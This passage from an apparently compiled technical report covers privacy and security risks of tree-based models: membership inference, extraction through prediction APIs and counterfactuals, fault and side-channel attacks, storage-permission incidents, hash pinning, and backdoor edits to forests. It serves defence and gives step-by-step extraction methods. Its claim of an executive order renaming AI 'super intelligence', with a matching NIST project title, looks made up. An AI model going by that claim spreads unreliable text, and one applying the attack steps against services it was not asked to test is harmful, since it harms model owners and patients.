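The saved file also needs checking. The wrapper stores the whole object with pickle or joblib, so the file contains the node counts, the extra copy of the model and the researcher's user name. The simulated attacks work from the model's predictions, so they would not detect these. If the TRE approves the model, it should release a version with only the fields needed for prediction.

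Version 2.0.1 of SACRO-ML came out on 25 September 2026. Its description lists the wrappers, LiRA, attribute inference, the structural checks, a readable report and a newer membership attack based on quantile regression, but not the comparison with the saved copy. A TRE can test whether that comparison still works by changing a setting after training, requesting release and checking whether the report mentions the change.

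A TRE can also make such attacks part of a wider review. HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes one at a Safe Haven in Dundee, where a technical expert attacks the model under worst-case assumptions and reports numerical risk scores before a risk assessment.

### Which training settings predict risk

LiRA takes a lot of computation because of its shadow models. Preen and Smith, who also work on SACRO-ML, tested whether checks that need less computation could identify risky models first. They used six datasets, including records of intensive-care and liver patients, and trained decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models with many combinations of settings. For each combination, they made ten random splits of the data, trained a model on each and attacked each model with 100 shadow models, or 1,000 shadow models in all.

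The settings that were riskiest on one dataset tended to be riskiest on the others. For random forests, the average rank correlation between datasets (Kendall's tau) was 0.72, which means that if one setting was riskier than another on one dataset, it was also riskier on a second dataset about 86% of the time. The averages for XGBoost and decision trees were 0.67 and 0.64.

Preen and Smith then derived simple rules from one intensive-care dataset to predict which settings would be among the riskiest 20%. The table lists the main rules.

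| Model | Settings rated as high risk |
|---|---|
| Decision tree that searches for the best split | Maximum depth of 8 or more, with a minimum leaf size of 7 or less |
| Random forest that considers a random subset of features at each split | Maximum depth of 4 or more, with more than 35 trees |
| XGBoost | Maximum depth of 4 or more, with more than 12 trees and `min_child_weight` of 3 or less |

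The default settings of all three models fall into the high-risk group. A deep decision tree stays in that group even with a minimum leaf size of 5, the value SACRO-ML's wrapper recommends. For random forests, the main rule does not depend on leaf size.

On the other five datasets, the rules were right for 91% of settings for decision trees, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost. Rating every setting as low risk would be right for 80%, so the rules help, but less than these figures suggest. The rules also rank settings only within one type of model. They don't flag a forest of 100 unlimited-depth trees that uses neither bagging nor random feature selection, even though its trees are nearly identical and the rules would flag any one of them alone.

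Avoiding the high-risk settings usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best achievable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. A TRE can therefore reasonably expect researchers to justify high-risk settings before it spends time running attacks.

### What a passed check means

To test the structural checks, Preen and Smith counted a model as risky only if it failed on degrees of freedom, group size and small class counts. They compared these classifications with several measures of LiRA's success. Depending on the measure, 93–99% of the models counted as risky had an attack score above zero (precision). But the rule identified only 46–51% of all models with such a score (recall).

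Of the models the rule did not flag, 65–80% also had a score above zero. Calling every model vulnerable would therefore have been right most of the time, which makes the high precision less impressive.

A score above zero can also be due to chance. When the attack was allowed to wrongly label at most 1% of non-members as members, it did significantly better than random guessing for only 451 of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. With a limit of 0.1%, it did so for 97. The small datasets probably contributed, because 1% of a few hundred people is only a few people.

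Preen and Smith devised a measure that gives better evidence. It compares the share of true members among the records the attack rated most likely to be members with the share among those it rated least likely. The difference was nearly always significant when they used the top and bottom 1% or 2% of records, and it tended to be larger for models that failed the structural checks. This supports using the checks to reject some models early, but not to approve the rest.

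Preen and Smith compare a passed check to a verdict of "not proven". One successful attack is enough to show that a model leaks, but a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work with the information it had. LiRA, for example, doesn't use node counts, so a poor LiRA score does not rule out a reconstruction attack on the file.

### Releasing the model or keeping it inside

A TRE can instead keep the model and let approved users query it there. They never receive the file with its thresholds and counts, and the TRE can withdraw access if someone discovers a new attack. Answers can still leak information, but the TRE can limit and record queries.

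The main argument for releasing a model is reproducibility. Preen and Smith note that other scientists cannot reproduce published results if the model can't leave the TRE. Another approved researcher could still query the model inside the TRE or retrain it from the original code and data, but a hospital abroad could not easily test it on its own patients, whose records it may not be allowed to upload. Jefferson and colleagues add that a model has to leave the TRE before anyone can deploy it.

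If other researchers only need to verify a result, keeping the model inside the TRE will often be enough. Release is easier to justify for a model that hospitals will use, if it passes the checks and the exported file contains no surplus attributes. In doubtful cases, it makes sense to start with access inside the TRE, because the TRE can release a model later but cannot recall every copy once it is released. A TRE that approved a forest in 2023 could not have tested it with DRAFT, which Ferry and colleagues published in 2024.

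## Answering queries without handing over the model

A TRE or a company that sells predictions can keep the model file on its own systems and return only answers to queries, which hides every surplus attribute. But the answers still depend on the model's thresholds, so a user who can choose the inputs can infer the model from the answers.

### How confidence scores identified leaves

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that models hosted on cloud services could be copied by querying them. One service, BigML, let customers train a decision tree and charge other users for its predictions. Each answer contained a prediction and a confidence score with five decimal places. In many trees, few leaves shared both values, so the pair usually identified the leaf an input had reached.

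The 15-record example tree outputs 0 for people under 60, 1 for people aged 60 or over with a BMI below 29, and 0.25 for everyone else. Suppose an attacker queries the tree with a 66-year-old's record and a BMI of 31, and gets 0.25. Changing the age to 0 changes the output to 0, so the tree tests age somewhere between 0 and 66. The attacker tries 33, keeps the half of the range in which the output changes, and repeats. Seven such queries locate the age threshold at 60. Eight more, on BMIs from 10 to 31 in steps of 0.1, locate the BMI threshold at 29. The attacker then repeats the search from an input in each new leaf until no more leaves are found.

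BigML also accepted incomplete records, which made the attack faster. If a record lacks the feature that a node tests, the service answers from that node. If every feature is blank, it answers from the root, and in the example tree that answer would be 5/15, or 0.33. The attacker then fills in one feature at a time, and the one that changes the answer is the feature the root tests.

The table shows five of the eight public BigML trees that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Agreement is the share of test records for which the copy and the original gave the same prediction.

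| Tree | Leaves | Distinct answers | Queries with complete records | Agreement | Queries with incomplete records | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 100% | 7,390 | 100% |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

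They repeated the German Credit attack on the live service, using one of their own accounts to copy a tree that belonged to another in about ten minutes.

A confidence score can also reveal how many training records a leaf holds. BigML calculated its scores from a confidence interval, which narrows as the number of records grows. If the score is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a common formula, a leaf with four positives and no negatives scores 0.51, and a leaf with seven negatives and no positives scores 0.65. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the record counts from those scores. They couldn't do this from the share of records in the majority class, which is 100% for both leaves.

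### Rounding or withholding the scores

Rounding the scores makes more leaves look alike. For four of the six classification trees, rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack. The other two stayed just as easy to copy until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding the scores didn't protect the two regression trees, whose predicted prices or costs already differed from leaf to leaf. It wouldn't protect the example tree either, because 0, 0.25 and 1 remain distinct even when rounded to one decimal.

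Withholding the scores gives more protection. With labels only and a cut-off of 0.5, two of the example tree's three leaves return "negative". An attacker who starts from the 66-year-old with a BMI of 31 and lowers the age sees no change in the label, so misses the age split. Starting from a BMI of 25, which gives "positive", the attacker can still find both thresholds. Returning only labels therefore slows the attacker and leaves gaps in what they learn, but it doesn't rule out a copy.

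*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) tested extraction of trees that return only labels, which Tramèr and colleagues had not done. Its method concentrates queries on inputs whose labels are most likely to change its current estimate of the tree. For a tree trained on the Adult census data, it needed 244,188 queries, compared with 18,323 for the 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which used leaf identifiers. The extracted tree was 80.2% accurate and the original 81.2%. Similar accuracy does not guarantee a faithful copy, and on the steak survey the accuracies also differed. The extracted tree was 73.1% accurate and the original 52.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test records.

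*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) reran the 2016 attack against services that return only the prediction. The attack's copies of eight classification trees agreed with the originals on 54–95% of records, and 54% is close to chance for a model with two classes. The attack copied one regression tree perfectly, with 28,088 queries, but ran out of time on a larger one. Returning only the prediction is therefore a useful restriction for classification but offers little protection for regression.

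If a service adds random errors to its labels, an attacker can remove most of them by repeating queries. When 10% of the answers are wrong at random, sending each query three times and taking the majority reduces the error to 2.8%. The service could prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input, but then honest users who got a wrong answer could not correct it by asking again.

Training with differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either, because the thresholds still determine the answers. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about the training data, but an attacker can still copy it easily.

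### Copying a forest from counterfactual explanations

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that combining the outputs of many trees does not protect a random forest from extraction if the service also explains how to change a decision. In 2016, it had seemed likely that this combination would make forests harder to extract than single trees. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different result, such as the same loan application with a lower debt. It is optimal if no smaller change would alter the result. An optimal counterfactual lies at the model's decision boundary, so the attacker gets a threshold without searching for it.

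The attack works as follows:

1. Treat the full range of possible inputs as a box, and query the point at its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest point inside the box that gets a different decision.
3. If there is one, split the box at the new value of each feature that changed, and start again with each part.
4. If there is none, the whole box has the same decision and needs no further queries.

In the example tree, suppose ages run from 20 to 100 and BMIs from 15 to 45. The centre, a 60-year-old with a BMI of 30, is negative. The nearest positive has a BMI just under 29, so the attacker splits the box there. The upper part contains no positives, so the attacker is finished with it. The centre of the lower part, a 60-year-old with a BMI of 22, is positive, and the nearest negative is just under 60 years old. After a split at 60, neither part contains a counterfactual.

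After five counterfactual queries, the attacker can be certain that the copy makes the same decision as the original for every possible input. Label queries alone can't establish this, because an untested input might still get a different answer. The copy doesn't distinguish the leaf with an output of 0 from the one with 0.25, since both give a negative decision.

Khouna and colleagues copied single trees trained on Adult, COMPAS, Default Credit and two other datasets. They tested forests only on COMPAS. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

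| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The attack needs far fewer queries than there are nodes because many nodes in a forest repeat the same thresholds or have no effect on the final decision. In these tests, doubling the number of nodes raised the number of queries by only about 30%.

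COMPAS is a favourable case for the attacker because this version has only five features, three of them binary. If feature *i* has *s*<sub>i</sub> different thresholds, the proven upper limit simplifies to

2 × (*s*<sub>1</sub> + 1) × (*s*<sub>2</sub> + 1) × … × (*s*<sub>m</sub> + 1) − 1

queries. For two features with ten thresholds each, that is 241. For six such features, it is about 3.5 million. Someone who already knew the model and only wanted to confirm it would need at least 2*n* + 1 queries for *n* thresholds, or 121 in the second case. The team proved that no attack that splits boxes in this way can have a better worst-case ratio between these two numbers. Real models may be far from the worst case, but the COMPAS results don't show how many queries a forest with 40 features would take.

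The attack also assumes that the service returns the nearest counterfactual and lets the user restrict the search to a box the user chooses. A service could refuse such restrictions, or return a counterfactual that is close but not necessarily the nearest. The attacker would lose the guarantee of an exact copy, but could still train a new forest on the answers. Older attacks of this kind reached 98–100% agreement with the COMPAS forests after 3,000 queries.

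A copy made this way contains no node counts, impurities or seeds, so an attacker can't simply run DRAFT on it. It does contain thresholds, and the membership attack on the cancer forest needed nothing else from its target. But that attack combined the thresholds of every tree, and this copy has only those that affect the forest's decisions.

### What each part of an answer reveals

The table shows what a service could return for the 66-year-old with a BMI of 31.

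| Field | Example | What it reveals | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | Negative | Which side of the decision boundary the input is on | Everyone who acts on the decision |
| Probability | 0.25 | Often the leaf, and its class shares | Clinicians weighing a risk; customers who set their own cut-off |
| Leaf index | Node 4 | The leaf, even if others have the same output | Developers; teams that feed leaf indices into another model |
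| Decision path | Age 60 or over, BMI 29 or over | The thresholds themselves | Auditors; staff who must justify a decision |
| Feature attributions | Age +0.20, BMI −0.29 | Which features are worth varying | Clinicians and case workers |
| Counterfactual | Positive if BMI were just under 29 | The nearest threshold that matters | People who want to change the outcome |

Leaf indices are especially revealing for forests. If a forest of 100 trees returns one index per tree, an attacker can change the age in a query and see exactly which trees send it to a different leaf. This undoes the protection that comes from averaging the trees' outputs, and an ordinary customer has no use for the indices.

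An attacker needs even fewer queries if the model returns decision paths. The attacker can reverse one test on a known path, send a record that matches the altered path and receive another complete path. Each query reaches a new leaf, so 26 queries would reveal all the paths in the German Credit tree, compared with 1,150 in the original attack.

Even feature attributions can help an attacker choose queries for copying a model. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) describes an attack on services that explain predictions with SHAP or LIME. LIME can also report a range around the value of each important feature. The attacker changes the values of the most important features, moving them just outside LIME's ranges when available, and trains a copy on the labels the service returns. With LIME, 10 queries were enough to copy a tree trained on the iris dataset. With SHAP, 1,000 queries produced a copy that agreed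 with a tree trained on the Adult dataset on 93.7% of test records.

These attackers already had one real record per class in the LIME attack and five in the SHAP attack, an advantage that matters most on a dataset as simple as iris. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues more generally that reported extraction results mostly reflect the data attackers start with, and so greatly overstate how effective the attacks are. This criticism applies less to the counterfactual attack, which starts without any records.

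Making the explanations less precise did not help. In *AUTOLYCUS*, adding moderate noise to LIME's ranges improved the copies because the attacker's queries covered more varied inputs. Stronger noise produced impossible ranges that would mislead honest users. Explanations can also help attackers target the training data. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites research in which counterfactuals made membership inference more effective.

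A better option is to restrict who can request explanations and for which inputs. A bank could give each rejected applicant one counterfactual, and only for an application it has checked. The applicant still learns what to change, but an attacker can no longer choose the centre of each box. Staff who need decision paths can view them on an internal system.

Services should also reject incomplete records, or send missing values down a stored direction so that every answer comes from a leaf.

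### Accounts, query limits and logs

Authentication blocks people without accounts, but the 2016 attacks used ordinary accounts. The main benefit of authentication is that it ties each query to a customer, so the provider can limit and log each customer's queries.

The next table shows how long some of the attacks would take with a limit of 100 queries per account per day. The ten accounts could belong to colluding customers or to one person with several identities.

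| Target and answers | Queries | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult tree, labels only | 244,188 | 6.7 years | 245 days |
| Adult tree, leaf identifiers | 18,323 | 184 days | 19 days |
| German Credit tree, confidence scores and incomplete records | 1,150 | 12 days | 2 days |
| Adult tree, labels and SHAP attributions (approximate copy) | 1,000 | 10 days | 1 day |
| COMPAS forest of 100 trees, optimal counterfactuals | 130 | 2 days | 1 day |

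A query limit can therefore make label-only extraction impractical for one person, but it hardly delays an attack that uses counterfactuals. Colluding users can share the work because different leaves or boxes need separate searches. The limit also has to be high enough for honest use. A hospital that scores 500 patients a day needs five times the allowance in the table, which cuts an attacker's waiting times to a fifth. A separate, much lower limit for explanations makes sense, since most users need them for only a few cases.

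Logs can reveal an attack in progress. A threshold search leaves a series of records that are identical except for one value, which is rare in real patient data. An attacker can hide this pattern by spreading the queries over several accounts or mixing them with genuine records, and it is uncertain how well rules for detecting it would work. The logs also contain the records that users sent, so a medical service has to protect the logs like any other patient data.

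Neither measure stops a customer from slowly collecting enough answers to copy the model. A hospital that scores 50,000 real patients over two years ends up with 50,000 labelled records, which it can use to train an approximate copy. A contract can forbid such copying, but the service has little chance of detecting it because the hospital's queries are part of its normal work.

### Models on hardware that an attacker controls

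Some models have to run on a device that the user owns, such as a medical sensor. The manufacturer can lock the memory so that nobody can read the model file, but the user can still interfere with the hardware while it makes a prediction. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers decision trees this way. The attacker causes brief faults that force the device down the wrong branch at a chosen node, then compares the answers to work out which feature and threshold the node uses.

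The team first simulated the faults for five trees and counted the queries, including the runs with faults.

| Tree | Leaves | Queries in the 2016 attack | Queries with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 9 | 169 | 164 |
| Diabetes Diagnosis | 11 | 256 | 248 |
| Medical Provider Charge | 50 | 2,541 | 1,718 |
| Bitcoin Price | 147 | 11,460 | 4,092 |
| Appliances Energy Prediction | 158 | 10,342 | 5,355 |

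The savings were negligible for small trees but substantial for large ones. Unlike the 2016 attack, this attack also recovered the order of the tests and any repeated use of a feature along a path.

They then tried real faults on a Raspberry Pi RP2350 board running the diabetes tree. They caused all 29 faults that the attack required, but only after many failed attempts. The detailed results list 703 extra runs, while the paper's introduction gives about 1,900. The board's built-in fault detection was off, so the test shows only that the attack is feasible on an unprotected device. Developers can use hardware that resets when it detects abnormal conditions, or run each prediction twice and compare the results. Boosted ensembles are harder to attack this way because the device reveals only the combined output of all the trees.

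Cloud customers who don't trust the company that runs the server can place the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep its contents secret even from the server's operator. Sander and colleagues found that an operator could still observe which branches a tree took on certain Intel and AMD processors. Using this information and between 55 and 20,632 ordinary queries, their algorithm copied ten trees with 100% agreement. The attack needed only plain predictions, so withholding confidence scores would not have prevented it.

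The weakness depends on the prediction software and how the developer compiled it. On the Intel processor, the computer-vision library OpenCV was vulnerable only in its debug version. Forests offer less protection here than against ordinary queries, because the operator can observe each tree separately. The leaf labels remain hidden, however, so the attacker has to estimate them. Prediction code that performs the same steps whichever branch a record takes would remove the leak, but it runs more slowly.

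## Controlling who can read and replace the stored model

A service that returns only predictions hides the model file from customers, but it has to load the file from storage, where other accounts can often read or change it. Two incidents show how outsiders can get that access. Neither was specific to tree-based models, but storage permissions work the same way for a random forest as for any other file.

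### An upload that went to an outsider's storage

When a developer uploads a model to Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, the upload software first puts the file in a cloud storage container called a bucket. If the developer didn't choose a bucket, versions of the software from early 2026 built a name from the project ID and region, such as `my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1`. They checked whether that bucket existed but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider who knew the project ID could create the bucket first and receive the model.

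*Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of this attack. The team let any logged-in Google Cloud account upload to and read from its bucket, so that the victim's software and Google's loading service would both work normally. It also set up a program that ran whenever a file arrived.

| Seconds after upload | Event |
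|---|---|
| 0 | The victim's software uploads `model.joblib` (601 bytes) |
| 0.80 | The attacker's program detects the file |
| 1.43 | The program replaces it with a malicious file (2,945 bytes) |
| 2.46 | Google's service reads the replacement |

When the victim deployed the model, the replacement ran the team's code on the system that served predictions. The code stole that system's access token, a temporary credential that let the team read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and list the names of the victim's database tables.

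The attack worked only if the default bucket did not exist yet, which is normal for a project new to Vertex AI in that region. The team reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. According to The Hacker News (2026), the team saw no attacks outside their own tests. Old versions of the software may still be running in notebooks and automated training jobs, which have to be updated separately. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list a similar flaw in the platform's experiment-tracking tool, disclosed in February 2026, that also let outsiders steal or alter models.

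Tree-based models use the same upload route. Google Cloud's instructions for scikit-learn save a random forest as `model.joblib`, the exact filename the attacker's program looked for. An attacker who received such a forest could keep a copy and run a reconstruction attack on its node counts. The 2.5-second limit on replacing the file did not apply to copying it.

XGBoost users can upload a `model.bst` file instead, which avoids pickle but does not prevent tampering. An attacker could change a threshold, but after detecting the file they would have only about 1.7 seconds to download, edit and replace it. That may be enough time for a small tree but not for a forest of several hundred megabytes.

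### A download link with full control

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub. The download link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to files in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In 2023, the security company Wiz examined the link and found that the token covered the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, and let visitors overwrite and delete files as well as read them (*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*).

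The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have added code that would run on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

The token was due to expire in October 2021, but the researchers extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. By then the link had worked for almost three years. Microsoft (2023) found that the link had exposed no customer data. Neither company reported altered models, but they published no logs or hashes that would let outsiders check.

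Microsoft's scanner had detected the link, but the company wrongly treated the finding as a false alarm. Administrators had little other chance of noticing the link. The storage account still appeared private, and Azure kept no record of the token because the user's browser had created it. Revoking such a token requires replacing the account's key, which disables every other token signed with that key.

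Microsoft said Azure had no security flaw and that users should handle such tokens carefully. Wiz recommended not using account-wide tokens for external sharing and keeping public files in a separate storage account. Separate storage is safer for tree-based models because, if a hospital publishes a reduced forest from the account that also holds the original, one badly configured link can expose all the node counts the hospital removed.

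### Who needs which permission

In both incidents, outsiders had more access than anyone needed to upload or download a model. It is safer to give each person or program only the rights its task requires. In the next table, the training job writes candidate models to a staging area. The registry keeps approved versions and records which one each deployment should load.

| Role | Read | Write | Delete | Approve |
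|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Training data | New candidates, without overwriting old ones | Nothing | No |
| Reviewer | Candidates and test results | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, but not their own models |
| Signing service | Approved candidates | Signatures | Nothing | No |
| Registry | Approved candidates and signatures | New versions; the deployment record | Old versions, after a set period | No |
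| Serving process | The version it runs | Nothing in model storage | Nothing | No |
| Auditor | Logs, hashes and permission lists | Nothing | Nothing | No |

An intruder who takes over the training job can submit a bad model but needs a reviewer's approval to put it into use, and a dishonest reviewer can only approve models that someone else has submitted. The reviewer should approve a particular hash rather than a file name, because someone could replace the file after the review and keep the same name. The registry has the most power in this arrangement, so the serving process should also check a signature that the registry cannot produce.

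The serving process never needs to write to model storage, because making predictions doesn't change the trees. It is one of the most exposed parts of the system, since it handles input from outside. If an intruder takes it over but can't write to storage, the team can replace the serving machine and reload a clean model. With write access, the intruder could change a threshold in the stored file, and the new machine would load the altered tree, as would any other hospitals using the same file.

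Read access should also be limited. The token stolen in the Vertex AI test gave access to other deployments' models, which a prediction service for one model does not need. Even with tighter limits, an intruder can read the model that the process is using, so that copy should contain no unneeded attributes.

A small hospital team can manage these restrictions with one person to train the model, another to review it, and occasional visits from an auditor, because the training job, signing service, registry and serving process use automated accounts. The main weakness is the administrator who can change the permissions. Requiring a second person to approve such changes prevents someone with one stolen password from removing the restrictions, but it slows down urgent repairs.

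Permissions on the organisation's own storage would not have stopped the Vertex AI attack, because the file went to someone else's bucket. The training job also needs a rule that blocks uploads to storage outside the organisation. Developers can reduce the risk by specifying their own bucket for every upload.

### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a copy left in an old notebook or a public code repository soon becomes useless. Microsoft recommends a lifetime of one hour or less for SAS links. Programs that need access for longer can request new credentials.

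A one-hour link would not have suited the researchers, who wanted the public to download their models for years and needed a permanent link that allowed people only to read the model files. Short lifetimes also give little protection against fast attacks, such as the 1.4-second replacement in the Vertex AI test. An intruder who controls the serving process can keep requesting new credentials until someone removes the intruder or blocks the account.

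### Fixed versions and pinned hashes

With immutable versions, nobody can overwrite a stored model. A corrected model gets a new version number, and the old file stays available for investigation or quick rollback. The deployment also has to specify an exact version. If it loads "latest", anyone who can add a version can change its predictions.

A model's name is not enough to identify it, even if the name has worked for years. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and upload a different model at the old address. They did this with models that Google and Microsoft still offered in their catalogues, and gained access to the machines that ran the replacements. In some other cases, the original author had moved the model before deleting the account. Hugging Face redirected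 users to the new address until someone claimed the old name, so users would notice no interruption.

After Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking important models and then copying them to storage the organisation controls. They also recommend requesting a specific commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. The identifier depends on the contents, so in practice an attacker cannot give a different model the same identifier.

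An organisation can do the same for its own files by pinning each deployment to a SHA-256 hash:

1. The reviewer approves a hash calculated from the file they tested.
2. The registry puts that hash in the deployment record, which the serving process can read but not change.
3. The serving process downloads the file once and calculates the hash of its local copy.
4. If the hashes match, it loads that same copy. Otherwise, it refuses to start and alerts the team.

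The third step matters because an attacker could replace the stored file after the check if the process downloaded it again to load it. The check also has to come before loading, since a malicious pickle file runs its code while it loads.

With this check, the swap in the Vertex AI test would have failed if the developer had calculated the hash before the upload. Developers who use Google's ready-made serving software don't control the loading step, so they may need their own serving container to add the check.

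Pinning can't detect a model that was already malicious when the reviewer approved it, and it fails if an intruder can change both the file and the deployment record. It also prevents automatic updates. If the team finds that version 3 contains node counts, it has to move every deployment to version 4 and block version 3, or a later rollback could bring the counts back.

### What encryption at rest leaves open

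Encryption at rest means that the storage service encrypts the files on its disks. It protects against someone who steals a disk but not against someone who takes over an authorised account. When that account requests the model, the service checks the account's permissions, decrypts the file and delivers it. An intruder using the credentials of the hospital's program therefore receives the same decrypted file as the program would.

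Encryption at rest does not stop an intruder from replacing the stored model. An intruder who controls an account with write access can upload an altered tree, and the storage service will encrypt that too.

If the encryption keys have separate permissions from the model files, a storage administrator who can copy the files but not use the keys gets only unreadable data. Giving each model its own key stops an intruder in one serving process from decrypting the other models. But a serving process must be able to decrypt its own model, so neither measure protects that model from someone who controls the process.

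### Logs and forgotten copies

Access logs record which account read, changed or deleted a file, and when. Normally, the serving process reads a deployed tree model's file when it starts, and the registry writes new versions after approval. Teams can therefore set an alert for a download by any other account or a write without a matching approval.

Logs also have gaps. Wiz notes that Azure customers must enable and pay for detailed logging on each storage account, and that the logs show only tokens that someone has used. In the Vertex AI attack, the swap happened in the attacker's bucket, so logs from the victim's buckets would not have shown it. Intruders may also try to delete evidence, so logs belong in separate storage where the accounts being logged cannot change them.

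Copies outside the registry need the same care. These are common places to find them:

- **Backups** may contain the full model long after the team has removed it from the registry. The private data in the Microsoft incident included computer backups that had nothing to do with the published models.
- **Caches** on serving machines can keep an altered or withdrawn model in use after the team has corrected the central copy.
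- **Notebooks** may contain a model file, a saved password or printed node counts, and researchers often share them by email or through code repositories.

A list of known copies makes it easier to withdraw a model, although it can't cover copies that outsiders have made. Backups that nobody can change are useful after an attack, but they also make it harder to delete a model that leaks personal data. One solution is to encrypt each version with its own key and destroy that key when the version must be deleted. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or of the unencrypted model.

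### What official guidance recommends

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends many of these measures, including two-person control over access to model weights, encryption keys in dedicated hardware, and a tamper-proof archive with a hash of each release stored elsewhere. The US National Security Agency wrote it with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that run AI systems built by others, especially where the threat is high. Its advice on weights is meant for neural networks, but a tree-based model's thresholds and leaf outputs need the same protection.

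NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that AI outputs generally get the same security classification as the input data. It would make sense to apply this rule to model files too, so that a forest that reveals patient records through its node counts has the same access restrictions as the records. For models from outside the organisation, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries recommend keeping a registry of versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved.

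NIST (2026) is working on more specific guidance for predictive AI, with résumé screening as one example. Its January outline proposes limiting users, services, models and pipelines to the minimum access they need, along with controls for changes, logs, file integrity and stored data. The outline was still the latest draft on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, in early December 2026. NIST had renamed the project in October after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

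All of these documents are advisory. The new guidance builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which is mandatory for US federal information systems but usually optional for private companies. Data protection laws can also impose duties, such as the EU General Data Protection Regulation's requirement that personal data have security appropriate to the risk. A model that reveals its training records may count as personal data. A hospital can also make the advice binding on a supplier by writing specific measures into the contract, such as pinned versions, a maximum credential lifetime and a deadline for deleting old copies.

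## Detecting an edited tree model through its predictions

Restricted write access and pinned hashes protect a model on an organisation's own systems. If another company hosts the model, the owner usually can't see which file that company loads or stop its staff from changing the file. The owner can still send queries and check whether the answers have changed. How reliably this detects an edit depends mainly on how many inputs the edit affects.

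### Why trees are easy to edit

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a known region of inputs. In the 15-record example tree, one leaf covers everyone aged 60 or over with a BMI below 29. Changing its output from 1 to 0 reverses the result for only those people. Moving a threshold has an equally predictable effect. Raising the age threshold from 60 to 80 sends everyone aged 60 to 79 to the under-60 leaf. Neither edit requires training data or retraining.

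In a random forest of 100 trees that each output a probability, changing one leaf moves the average prediction by at most 0.01. Boosted models have no such limit because they add up leaf outputs, which can be of any size.

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, studied how well someone can add a rule to a tree ensemble that gives a chosen label to every input whose selected features fall within certain ranges. For example, a rule could label every image of a handwritten digit as an 8 if it has a small white patch near one corner. An attacker could use such a rule as a backdoor, with the patch as the secret trigger. The same method could add a doctor's knowledge that the training data lacks. The team released its code as EKiML, which Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, present as a tool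 for attacking and defending random forests.

The experiments used six public datasets and 20 random rules for each. The team added the rules either by retraining with extra records or by editing the finished trees. The table shows the average results of direct edits to random forests.

| Dataset | Trees | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after | Trigger inputs with the target label before | Trigger inputs with the target label after |
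|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 100 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | 200 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Cod-RNA (genetic sequences) | 100 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 30.5% | 100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Sensorless (motor faults) | 200 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 9.2% | 100% |
| Microsoft Malware Prediction | 300 | 71.0% | 71.0% | 56.2% | 100% |

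Measuring accuracy on ordinary test records would therefore not have revealed the edits. On the last two datasets, where the team also tried nine rules at once, accuracy still changed by no more than 0.002 percentage points. Random rules like these rarely apply to ordinary records. A rule that covered many real patients would be easier to notice.

Huang and colleagues also tested three defences:

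- **Pruning** removes branches that don't improve accuracy on clean data. After pruning, the directly edited forests still gave every trigger input the target label.
- **Outlier detection** looks for inputs on which the trees disagree unusually often, or which take paths unlike those of any training record. Both signals separated trigger inputs from ordinary ones very well, but the defender needs the whole model and has to wait for a trigger input to arrive.
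- **Recovering the rule** with a solver identified exactly the right features in four of the six directly edited forests. In the other two, it found the right features but added an extra one. This took from 19 seconds for Iris to almost nine hours for MNIST, and the solver started from 100 sample inputs, half of which contained the trigger.

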